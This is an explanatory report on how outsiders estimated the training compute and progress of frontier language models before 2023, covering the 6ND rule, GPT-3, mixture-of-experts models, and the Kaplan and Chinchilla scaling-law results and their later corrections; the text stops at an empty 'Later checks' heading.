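# What public signals revealed about the scale and progress of frontier neural network training before 2023

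## Training runs and what outsiders could see of them

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs through a very large number of multiplications and additions. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a training run is one continuous process of fitting them to data. Between 2018 and 2022, a small group of companies and laboratories trained language models, which are networks that predict text, at a fast-growing scale. The best-known models had about 100 million parameters in 2018 and 175 billion in May 2020.

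Nobody outside those organisations could observe the training directly. Academics, policy analysts and engineers at rival firms inferred what was happening from published experiments, hardware announcements, figures in technical papers and any models they could try themselves. Sometimes their only evidence was that nothing new had appeared for a while. They were mainly interested in frontier models, those at or near the largest training compute of their time.

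### What happens in a run

Engineers first split the training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how far off these predictions are. It is the average, over the text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one in eight gives a loss of about 2.1 for that token, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. Training processes the text in batches, adjusting every parameter after each batch in the direction that lowers the loss.

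A model's size is its parameter count. Its training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in the final training run. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), by Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI, counts only the final run because developers rarely reported anything else. The figure excludes failed attempts and preliminary experiments, so it understates the compute used by the whole project.

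Loss tends to fall smoothly as training runs grow, and a scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data or training compute.

### Calculating training compute

An outsider could often work out training compute from two published numbers, the model's parameter count and the number of tokens processed in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the calculation for the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models of the period. The calculation starts with the forward pass, which produces a prediction. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass of a network with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token.

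The backward pass then finds how a change in each parameter would alter the loss. It costs about twice as much as the forward pass, for a reason that Epoch AI's researchers give in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. Every layer of the network has to compute one set of slopes for its own parameters and another to hand back to the layer before it, and each set takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass did. That adds 4N operations, which brings the total to 6N per token. For a run of D tokens:

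training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The rule omits some of the operations in attention, the step in which a Transformer relates a token to the ones before it. The number of these operations depends on how much text the model has in view. For GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI published in May 2020, the term for them in Kaplan and colleagues' formula comes to about 4.8 billion operations per token in the forward pass. That is 1.4 per cent of the 350 billion in the main term, which is small enough to ignore.

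OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in a paper by Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which gives 300 billion training tokens. So:

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

The same paper puts the total at 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations, so the total is 3.14 × 10^23 operations.

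The two figures agree, but this does not confirm them, because OpenAI's appendix shows that it multiplied the same three factors, with a slightly more exact parameter count. Hardware figures do not quite provide an independent check either. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) lists 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips, each running at 24.6 trillion operations per second, for 14.8 days. Multiplying these also gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations. But the paper's note on sources credits OpenAI with measuring the speed and the total operations, and does not mention the days. The 14.8 days is probably just the total divided by the chips' combined speed.

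T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, is a better test of outside estimates. Brown and colleagues, who worked for a competitor, estimated that training it took 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. They used a factor of 3 instead of 6 because T5 uses only half its parameters on any one token. Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, measured Google's runs and reported 4.05 × 10^22 FLOP. The outside estimate was about a fifth too low, which is quite good for a calculation that needs two numbers from a paper.

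The larger danger was using the wrong value for D, the number of tokens the model processes, which can differ from the number in the dataset. OpenAI's filtered web text came to 570 gigabytes, or roughly 400 billion tokens. GPT-3 processed less than half of it during training, but went through Wikipedia more than three times. Yet *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes GPT-3 as trained on 570 gigabytes of text. Converting that figure to tokens and using it as D would have given 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a third too high.

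Many later compute figures come from the same multiplication. The table of models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists Gopher, a model from the London laboratory DeepMind, at 5.46 × 10^23 FLOP. This is exactly six times the model's 280 billion parameters times its 325 billion tokens. A figure calculated this way gives no information beyond the parameter and token counts.

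Because the rule multiplies parameters by training tokens, the same amount of compute can train many different models. The compute used for GPT-3 could also have trained a model with 35 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. The split between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute is called compute-optimal, and researchers' estimates of it changed sharply between 2020 and 2022.

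### Why parameter counts can mislead

All of this assumes a dense model, one that uses every parameter on every token. A sparse model, also known as a mixture-of-experts model, does not. Parts of the network exist in many alternative copies, the "experts", and a small routing component picks one or two of them for each token. The rest sit idle until another token needs them. Du, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *GLaM*, a paper on one of Google's sparse models, compared the total parameters of several systems with the number active on each token:

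| Model | Kind | All parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | dense | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| GShard | sparse | 600 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Switch-C | sparse | 1.5 trillion | 1.5 billion |
| GLaM | sparse | 1.2 trillion | 96.6 billion |

For mixture-of-experts models, the 6ND rule should count only the active parameters, as *Estimation*, the guide to Epoch AI's database, does. Switch-C, described in *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021), had 143 times the parameters of the largest T5 model but needed about a seventh of the operations per sequence of text. It also had nine times the parameters of GPT-3, but by Patterson and colleagues' figures its training took about a quarter of GPT-3's compute. That was less than Google had used to train Meena, a dense chatbot of 2.6 billion parameters.

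The idle parameters still contribute something. Switch-C reached a somewhat lower loss than the big T5 model after the same number of training steps, so counting only its active parameters would underestimate it. Outsiders in 2021 could therefore learn little from a trillion-parameter headline until they knew which kind of model it referred to.

### From buying the chips to releasing the model

In May 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer that it had built for OpenAI. The Next Web reported in *Microsoft just built ‘one of the top five most powerful’ supercomputers* (2020) that the machine had 10,000 GPUs, the graphics chips on which developers train large networks, and that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before. Design and deployment took six months, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Says It’s Built a Top-Five Supercomputer in the Cloud for AI*.

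News of this kind lets outsiders estimate the most computation a developer could use. At the speed that Patterson and colleagues listed for GPT-3, 10,000 such chips perform about 2 × 10^22 operations a day, enough for a training run six times the size of GPT-3's in three months of uninterrupted work. The announcement did not reveal whether any training run had started or finished. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 by then, and published the paper the same month.

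A training run leaves no public trace. Google's large runs of 2019 and 2020 lasted between three days and a month, and their dates became public only because Patterson and colleagues published them in a paper about carbon emissions. They date the Switch Transformer run to October 2020, and the paper on the model appeared in January 2021. The disclosure lag, meaning the time between the end of a run and the first public confirmation that the model exists, was therefore two or three months.

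Staff then test the model internally for bias, routes to misuse and other failures, a practice called red-teaming. Outsiders see nothing of this either, and it can last as long as the developer likes. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023. The 2021 discussion of large language models that gave the 570-gigabyte figure called GPT-3 "one of the largest publicly-disclosed language models", which allowed for larger ones that nobody had announced.

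Papers usually gave outsiders the most information. Brown and colleagues published parameter and token counts, the mixture of training data, the type of chip and a compute total, but not the number of chips or the length of the run. Such omissions were common, and Epoch AI's researchers complained of them when they built their dataset. Guessing the missing details could produce large errors. Patterson and colleagues describe an earlier outside estimate of the energy Google used in an automated search for better network designs. The estimators assumed that the search used full-size tasks, but Google had used small stand-ins, so the energy estimate was almost 19 times too high for an average organisation.

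Published results could also attract little attention. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, the independent writer Gwern Branwen observed that OpenAI had released the paper without a blog post and that researchers had shown little interest. Branwen was struck by how little compute GPT-3 had used. It had ten times as many parameters as any earlier dense language model, but training it took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, only about twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program DeepMind unveiled in 2017. Branwen took this as a sign that much larger runs were affordable.

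More people took notice when OpenAI opened limited access through an API, a service that lets customers send text to a model running on the company's computers. An API lets outsiders test directly what a model can do, including things that no benchmark in the paper covered. It doesn't show how many parameters the model has or how many training tokens it used, so outsiders can only guess at the model's scale if the developer withholds those figures.

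Some developers also publish a model's weights, which are its trained parameters, so anyone can download and count them to find the model's size. The number of training tokens still has to come from the developer, because the files do not record it.

Few models went through every stage in public. OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 and offered access through an API but did not release the weights, whereas Google released both the code and the weights for Switch Transformer. A company could also delay a model's paper for a year or never write one, and outsiders could not tell a model whose paper was delayed from one that did not exist.

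### The developers

OpenAI, in San Francisco, built the GPT series, mostly on Microsoft's computers. Google Brain and DeepMind, both part of Alphabet, worked separately until 2023. Microsoft also trained its own language models and built Megatron-Turing NLG, a dense model with 530 billion parameters, with the chipmaker Nvidia. Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, to researchers in May 2022. Former OpenAI staff, several of whom had co-written the GPT-3 paper, founded Anthropic in 2021. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, published the weights of its models. The main groups in China were Huawei, Baidu and Tsinghua University, and the main one in South Korea was the internet company Naver.

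### The evidence available before 2023

Published scaling experiments were the most systematic evidence, since they showed how loss changed with size and allowed anyone to extend the curve. Compute estimates from papers were fairly accurate where developers gave the inputs, but they covered only the runs that developers chose to describe. Release dates showed how long competitors took to match GPT-3, which depended partly on how hard the work was and perhaps more on who was trying. Forecasters used these sources to make dated predictions of capability that later results could prove wrong. The absence of a larger model was the hardest signal to interpret, because observers had to decide whether nobody had trained one or a developer had trained one without announcing it. In a few cases, most notably Gopher and GPT-4, developers later disclosed when they had trained the model.

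## Experiments on language models, 2017 to 2020

Training GPT-3 cost about $5 million, according to an estimate that Branwen quotes in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Few organisations would spend that much without some idea of how good the model would be. Developers can get that idea from scaling experiments, which use many cheap training runs to predict the result of an expensive one. Researchers at Baidu, MIT and OpenAI published such experiments between 2017 and 2020, and outsiders could use the published graphs to estimate how well a model would predict text before anyone had announced it.

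### How a scaling experiment works

The researcher chooses one network design, one dataset and one measure of error, then trains many small models that differ in a single quantity. That quantity may be model size, the amount of training text or the training compute. Each run gives one point on a graph with logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. The points often fall close to a straight line, and a straight line on such axes is a power law:

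loss = (A / x)^α

Here x is the quantity that varies, A is a constant that sets the height of the line, and α, the exponent, is its steepness. The researcher fits the line by finding A and α, then extends it to values of x that nobody has tried.

Extending such a line can fail because it must eventually flatten. A power law falls towards zero as x grows, but a language model's loss cannot reach zero, because writers often have several reasonable choices for the next word and no model can reliably predict which one they picked. The experiment gives little indication of where the flattening starts.

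### Learning curves before 2020

The method is older than neural language models. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, studied the task of choosing the right word from a set that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Correctly written text already contains the answers, so the examples needed no hand labelling. Banko and Brill trained four simple learning algorithms on up to a billion words, when most researchers in the field compared their methods on a million words or fewer.

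At the Chinese internet company Baidu, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* that the error in those results appeared to follow a power law. To find out whether neural networks in general did the same, they tested translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each field they took a leading model and a large dataset, and cut the data into portions, each about twice the size of the last. For each portion they searched for the best model size, then measured that model's error on examples kept out of training. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

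On every task, error followed a power law in the amount of data, but the exponents differed widely. The last column below, calculated from the exponents, gives the increase in data that would halve the error.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, words | loss | 0.066 | 36,000 times |
| Language model, characters | loss | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
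| Translation, German to English | wrong tokens | 0.128 | 220 times |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Image classification | wrong labels | 0.309 | 9 times |

The figures for language models are extrapolated far beyond the data Baidu had, but they show why developers came to want the most text and the largest computers for language. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), three of the same researchers used the curves in reverse to calculate how much data a target error would require, and language again needed the most.

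Theory had suggested exponents of 0.5 or 1, so these values could only be found by experiment. Hestness and colleagues also found that the exponent seemed to depend on the task and hardly at all on the network. Two quite different designs of word model gave almost the same exponent. Making a network deeper or changing its training algorithm moved the line up or down but did not change its slope. This was encouraging for outsiders, since an exponent measured on one company's model might also apply to another's.

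The largest models' error tended to drift above the line. Hestness and colleagues responded by adjusting the training settings, which usually closed much of the gap. This was reasonable, because larger models are harder to train, but it means that a researcher who sees the line bend cannot easily tell whether the cause is a poor choice of settings or a real limit.

Baidu's curves followed data, with model size adjusted to suit. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied both at once, on six image datasets and three language datasets. Their basic formula adds three terms:

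error ≈ a / n^α + b / m^β + c

The first term shrinks as the number of training examples n grows, the second shrinks as the parameter count m grows, and c is the error that would remain with unlimited data and parameters. If the first term is much larger than the second, adding parameters hardly reduces the error.

They then tested whether small runs could predict large ones. For one dataset of images and one of Wikipedia text, they fitted the formula only to models with up to a sixteenth of the full parameter count and up to an eighth of the data. Its predictions for the larger combinations were off by an average of 4.5 per cent for the images and 0.5 per cent for the text. This is good evidence for the method, although they already had the large results when they made the predictions. Their largest language model was also modest in size, with 41 million parameters, compared with 1.5 billion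 in a model OpenAI had announced that year.

### OpenAI's three power laws

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published the same kind of experiment at a much larger scale. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary. The text, about 23 billion tokens, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. A standard run made 250,000 updates on batches of 524,288 tokens, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the text.

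They fitted one power law for each of three quantities:

| What varies | Loss | Effect of doubling it | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size N | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 5% lower | 16% lower |
| Training text D, in tokens | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 6% lower | 20% lower |
| Training compute C, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 3% lower | 11% lower |

Each law applies only when the other quantities do not limit the model's performance. The law for compute also assumes that the developer picks the best model size for the compute budget.

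If a developer increases training compute from 100 to 1,000 petaflop/s-days, the formula predicts that the loss will fall by about 11 per cent (a factor of 10^−0.05), from 2.11 to 1.88. The typical probability that the model assigns to the token that actually comes next rises from 12 to 15 per cent. This gain looks small for ten times the compute, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. But the gain was predictable, and the trend held across eight orders of magnitude of compute.

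Kaplan and colleagues found that little about the network besides its parameter count affected the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and the same number of parameters. Models trained on the Reddit-linked pages also improved at nearly the same rate on books and Wikipedia, which they were not trained on.

The trends in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) looked clean partly because of what the researchers chose to plot. They left embedding parameters out of model size because counting them blurs the trend, and they left one-layer models out of the fits because those make a visible lump in the curve. Both choices are defensible. The researchers also acknowledged that they had no solid theory of why the laws hold, which made it difficult to say when to trust them.

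### Spending extra compute on larger models

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size for a given amount of training compute C grows as C^0.73, and the number of training tokens as C^0.27. By this result, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about five times as large on about twice as many tokens.

There is an apparent clash here, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses. The exponent for data (0.095) is larger than the one for model size (0.076), so one might expect extra text to be the better purchase. The answer lies in a second formula, for a model of size N after S updates:

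loss = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

N_c and S_c are fitted constants. The second term has an exponent ten times as large as the first, so a moderate number of updates makes it small. After that, further training achieves little, and only a larger N lowers the loss much. To find the best split of compute between model size and updates, the researchers fixed the compute and solved for the N that gives the lowest loss. The best choice is to stop training when the loss is still about 10 per cent above the value it would finally reach. Researchers at the time usually trained to within perhaps 2 per cent. By the formula, stopping early with a model 2.7 times as large reaches the same loss with 65 per cent less compute.

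Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "Big models may be more important than big data." Baidu's earlier results suggested the opposite. The size of its best word models had grown more slowly than the data, so that a model twice as large went with about 2.7 times the text. In OpenAI's fits, doubling the model required only about 1.7 times the text to avoid overfitting, which means memorising the training text at the expense of performance on new text. Kaplan and colleagues mentioned the disagreement in their review of earlier work but did not explain it. The two groups had used different kinds of network, so outsiders had some reason to prefer the newer result. The disagreement was still a sign that the best balance between parameters and text was less settled than the rate at which loss fell with scale. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that developers had been training their large models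 on too little text.

The laws also contradicted each other when extended far enough. Compute-efficient training adds new text so slowly that the law for compute eventually predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of about ten. They expected the laws to break down at that point or earlier.

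### GPT-3 as a test of the extrapolation

Four months later, Brown and colleagues published GPT-3, which they presented partly as a test of the power law. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all on the same number of tokens. The largest had 117 times as many parameters as the largest model in the January study. By the 6ND rule, a standard training run of that earlier model took about 14 petaflop/s-days, so GPT-3 used roughly 270 times as much compute.

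Brown and colleagues extended the trend by two orders of magnitude with GPT-3 and saw "only a slight (if any) departure from the power-law". Unlike the MIT check, this result tested a real prediction, because nobody had trained a dense language model on that scale when the formula was published. GPT-3's compute was also within a factor of ten of the point where Kaplan and colleagues thought the laws might fail.

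The test had two weaknesses. First, OpenAI had changed the training setup slightly, using a broader mixture of text and a context window twice as long. The constants in the January formula depend on such details, so the comparison mostly tested the slope of the line. Second, small bends are very hard to see on a line this flat. If the exponent had slipped from 0.050 to 0.045, the next tenfold increase in compute would have lowered the loss by 10 per cent instead of 11. In the worked example above, that is a difference of about 0.02, roughly how much the loss varied between Kaplan and colleagues' runs with different random starting points. The result rules out a sharp bend below GPT-3's scale but is weaker evidence against a gradual one.

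Some well-informed outsiders had expected the scaling curves to bend sharply, or at least noticeably. Branwen had read the scaling papers but also looked at the large models of 2019 and early 2020, including Google's T5 and Meena and Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. Their results suggested that the curves had started to bend, and that going beyond about 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. Branwen had also expected OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, to be closer to 100 billion parameters than 175 billion. Branwen wrote this account after the GPT-3 paper came out, so it is a recollection and not a dated forecast, but Branwen had no obvious motive to invent a mistake.

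The error also rested on public evidence. Comparing finished models from different laboratories mixes the effect of scale with differences in training text, training settings and benchmarks. A scaling experiment keeps those fixed and changes one thing. The controlled experiment was the better guide in this case, even though its largest model was less than a tenth the size of Turing-NLG.

### From loss to abilities

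A developer who can predict a future model's loss still does not know what the model will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared this to economic growth, which is smooth overall but does not show which technologies are behind it.

GPT-3's results showed both smooth and uneven progress. Brown and colleagues found that scores on most benchmarks rose fairly steadily with model size, and accuracy on one set of trivia questions rose particularly smoothly. Other researchers had noticed that doubling model size between two recent systems gained only 1.5 per cent on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then scored 76 per cent on the test, against a previous best of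 68, and 86 per cent when the prompt included solved examples.

Yet the same model did little better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and it struggled with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. No one could have predicted from the loss curve which tasks the model would do poorly on.

Branwen thought that scores on standard benchmarks did not reflect the humour and inventiveness of GPT-3's writing, or how readily it picked up a new task from examples in the prompt. To predict a model's abilities, observers also had to estimate how its loss would translate into performance on tasks, which forecasters later attempted with mixed results.

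Brown and colleagues thought that training on text prediction alone was likely to hit limits eventually, partly because the objective gives every token equal weight and partly because the model has no experience of the physical world. They proposed remedies including learning from human judgements and adding images.

### First reactions to the paper

Knowledgeable readers disagreed about whether GPT-3 was news. Within days of its release in May 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist, an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, published *GPT 3 a disappointing paper*, which described the new model as "just a bigger GPT-2" and the GPT-3 paper as dull research on Transformers. Some commenters objected. One welcomed the criticism but disagreed with much of the post, and saw the GPT-3 paper as confirming a prediction.

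Branwen agreed that the design was old, even obsolete, but drew the opposite conclusion. If a plain design from 2018 kept improving merely because OpenAI made it larger, a developer with more money could expect more of the same. Branwen estimated that a model with trillions of parameters would cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million. The dispute had little to do with the facts in the paper, which offered few new ideas but gave the most useful evidence yet about future training runs.

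By July the general press was covering GPT-3. Mind Matters (2020) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the Independent that the hype was "way too much" and that GPT-3 was "just a very early glimpse". The second remark was probably more informative about what OpenAI would do next.

Expert opinion had shifted by early 2021. Participants in the discussion behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came just from scaling up the model and its data, and several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3. In May 2022 Branwen wrote in *Scaling hypothesis revisited* that "the curves have not bent".

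### What the papers signalled about OpenAI's plans

The January paper was a clue to what OpenAI would do. It concluded that larger models would keep improving, that most extra compute should go into size, and that engineers should work on splitting big models across many chips. A laboratory that believed this had a strong reason to train a much larger model. All ten authors later co-wrote the GPT-3 paper.

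Brown and colleagues cited the scaling laws as their reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. One of their mid-sized models had nearly ten times as many parameters as RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 Meta model, but took about the same compute to train. For GPT-3's compute, Kaplan and colleagues' formula for the best model size gives an even larger model, with roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on how one corrects for batch size.

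Outsiders in mid-2020 could therefore guess the direction fairly confidently, since OpenAI had published a rule, followed it and found that it worked. They could say much less about timing. The budget seems to have been tight, because Brown and colleagues reported that a bug had left some benchmark questions in GPT-3's training text and that repeating the run would have cost too much.

The papers gave even less information about other developers. A scaling study uses far less compute than the model it predicts, and the largest standard run in the January paper used less than half a per cent of GPT-3's compute. Any large company could have run its own study and kept the results private, and a laboratory whose results departed from the trend would have had little reason to publish them.

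## The 2022 finding that large models had been trained on too little text

Developers mostly followed OpenAI's advice to spend extra compute on size. Between 2020 and early 2022, several companies built dense language models larger than GPT-3 and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI had. In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind argued in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that training such large models on so little text had wasted much of the compute. DeepMind had recently made the same choice with Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter model.

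### Three estimates of the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the optimal model size for any compute budget.

For the first estimate, the researchers trained each model size for four different lengths of time, then used the training curves to find which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.

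The second method in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" used nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. For each budget, the researchers trained models of many sizes and used the full budget on every model, so larger models were trained on fewer tokens. Plotting loss against model size gave a U-shaped curve for each budget. They fitted a parabola to each curve to find its lowest point, which marks the best model size for that budget.

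For the third, they fitted a single formula for loss to all the runs. The table compares the results with those of Kaplan and colleagues.

| Estimate | Parameters grow as | Tokens grow as | With ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 3.2 times the parameters, 3.2 times the tokens |
| Fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 3.1 times, 3.2 times |
| Formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 2.9 times, 3.5 times |
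| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | 5.4 times, 1.9 times |

So a developer who doubles the parameters should also roughly double the text. The first two methods put the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. The second method gave similar exponents on a different collection of web text (0.50) and on computer code (0.53).

Hoffmann and colleagues also tested the two rules directly. For 10^21 FLOP of training, the best model size is about 4.7 billion parameters under Kaplan and colleagues' rule and about 2.9 billion under the new one. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one had the lower final loss.

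### Chinchilla and Gopher

The three methods implied that the best model trainable with Gopher's compute would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. By the 6ND rule, training it took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 5.5 × 10^23 for Gopher.

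| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6% | 60.0% | 43.9% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% | not given |
| Natural Questions, factual questions | 35.5% | 28.2% | 29.9% |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 77.4% | 74.5% | 76.2% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and on 58 of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters, on nearly every test where DeepMind had scores for both.

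The comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher was not perfectly controlled. DeepMind also used a better training algorithm for Chinchilla, and the new setup alone lowered the loss in a test on a 680-million-parameter model. Chinchilla was also trained on much more text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages. Hoffmann and colleagues raised this problem and gave more weight to tests such as MMLU, where they thought it was less of a concern. They had only two comparable runs at this scale. Chinchilla is therefore strong evidence that a much smaller model can outperform a larger one trained with the same compute, but weaker evidence that 70 billion parameters was the best size.

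### The loss formula

The third estimate used this formula for the loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. The formula has the same three-term form as the one Rosenfeld and colleagues had fitted to much smaller models in 2019.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and it shrinks by about a fifth each time the parameter count doubles. The third term is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, and it shrinks by a little less than a fifth each time the number of tokens doubles.

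For GPT-3's settings, 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives:

1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00

Most of the avoidable loss comes from the shortage of text. By the formula, doubling the parameters would have lowered GPT-3's loss by about 0.013, while doubling the text, which would have taken the same compute as doubling the parameters, would have lowered it by 0.044.

The formula also gives the model that would match GPT-3's loss of 2.00 with the least compute. That model has about 15 billion parameters and is trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. Its size term is larger than GPT-3's, at 0.14, but its text term is smaller, at 0.17. Training it would take 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of what GPT-3 used.

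This calculation describes a hypothetical model trained with DeepMind's methods and text, so 2.00 is not a measurement of GPT-3. It also extrapolates well beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 16 billion parameters.

### Why Kaplan and colleagues had reached a different answer

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run, and the last stretch at a low rate improves the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had planned every run for about 130 billion tokens and measured the loss along the way. A model measured after 10 billion tokens had not yet reached the low-rate stretch, so its loss was higher than that of a model whose schedule was planned for 10 billion.

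This plausible explanation turned out to be mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues analysed more than 900 training runs. They first imitated OpenAI's setup, then changed one thing at a time. The table gives the exponent for the best model size on one of their two datasets.

| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close to OpenAI's | 0.84 |
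| Also count the last layer's computation | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also fit the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate for each model instead | 0.50 |

The first change is to count the compute used by the layer that turns a model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer and the embedding table out of their compute figures. That hardly matters for a large model, but this layer accounts for about 90 per cent of the compute in the smallest models Porian and colleagues trained.

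Warmup is the opening phase of a training run, when the learning rate climbs from near zero. OpenAI used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, so at low budgets a small model could use up its compute before warmup ended. The batches were also too large for small models, which got only a few hundred updates.

These faults all made the best model at low compute budgets look smaller than it was, so the best size appeared to grow faster with compute than it really did. In the OpenAI-style setup, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters appeared to fall from about 1,500 at the lowest budget to 8 at the highest. After the corrections, it stayed between 14 and 16.

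Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mainly by calculation. They took DeepMind's formula, left out the embedding parameters as Kaplan and colleagues had, and simulated models in OpenAI's size range. The simulated data gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

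The two studies disagree about how much of the gap this explains. Pearce and Song attribute most of it to the counting, while Porian and colleagues found that the counting explained less than half. They differ partly because they started from different figures. OpenAI's raw exponent was 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues reduced to 0.73 by correcting for batch size. Pearce and Song started from the corrected figure, so they had a smaller gap to explain. Porian and colleagues' account is probably more complete, since they ran experiments at about the scale of OpenAI's.

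In both accounts, leaving out the embeddings, which had made OpenAI's graphs look clean, also skewed the company's advice. Outsiders in 2020 could hardly have worked this out from the paper. Their best clue was that Baidu's earlier experiments had favoured more text.

### Errors in DeepMind's formula

The 2022 paper was also inconsistent. The formula from one of its three methods implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods gave about 20, and Chinchilla was trained at about that ratio.

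In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to find out why. DeepMind had not published its raw results, so they recovered data on 245 runs from a graph in the paper, reading model size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour. The published formula fitted these points badly. Its margin of error was also implausibly narrow, and they estimated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

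There were two causes. DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which is enough to inflate the text term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before it found the best constants, as one of the lead researchers confirmed. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula, and the new constants change the GPT-3 example considerably:

| | Published in 2022 | Corrected in 2024 |
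|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.366 |
| Cheapest match for GPT-3: parameters | 15 billion | 41 billion |
| Cheapest match for GPT-3: tokens | 1.2 trillion | 0.78 trillion |
| Share of GPT-3's compute | 33% | 61% |

The bottom three rows are calculated from the constants above them. GPT-3 still looks too large for the amount of text it was trained on, but anyone who used the published formula in 2022 would have estimated that two-thirds of the compute could be saved, instead of about two-fifths.

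### Later checks

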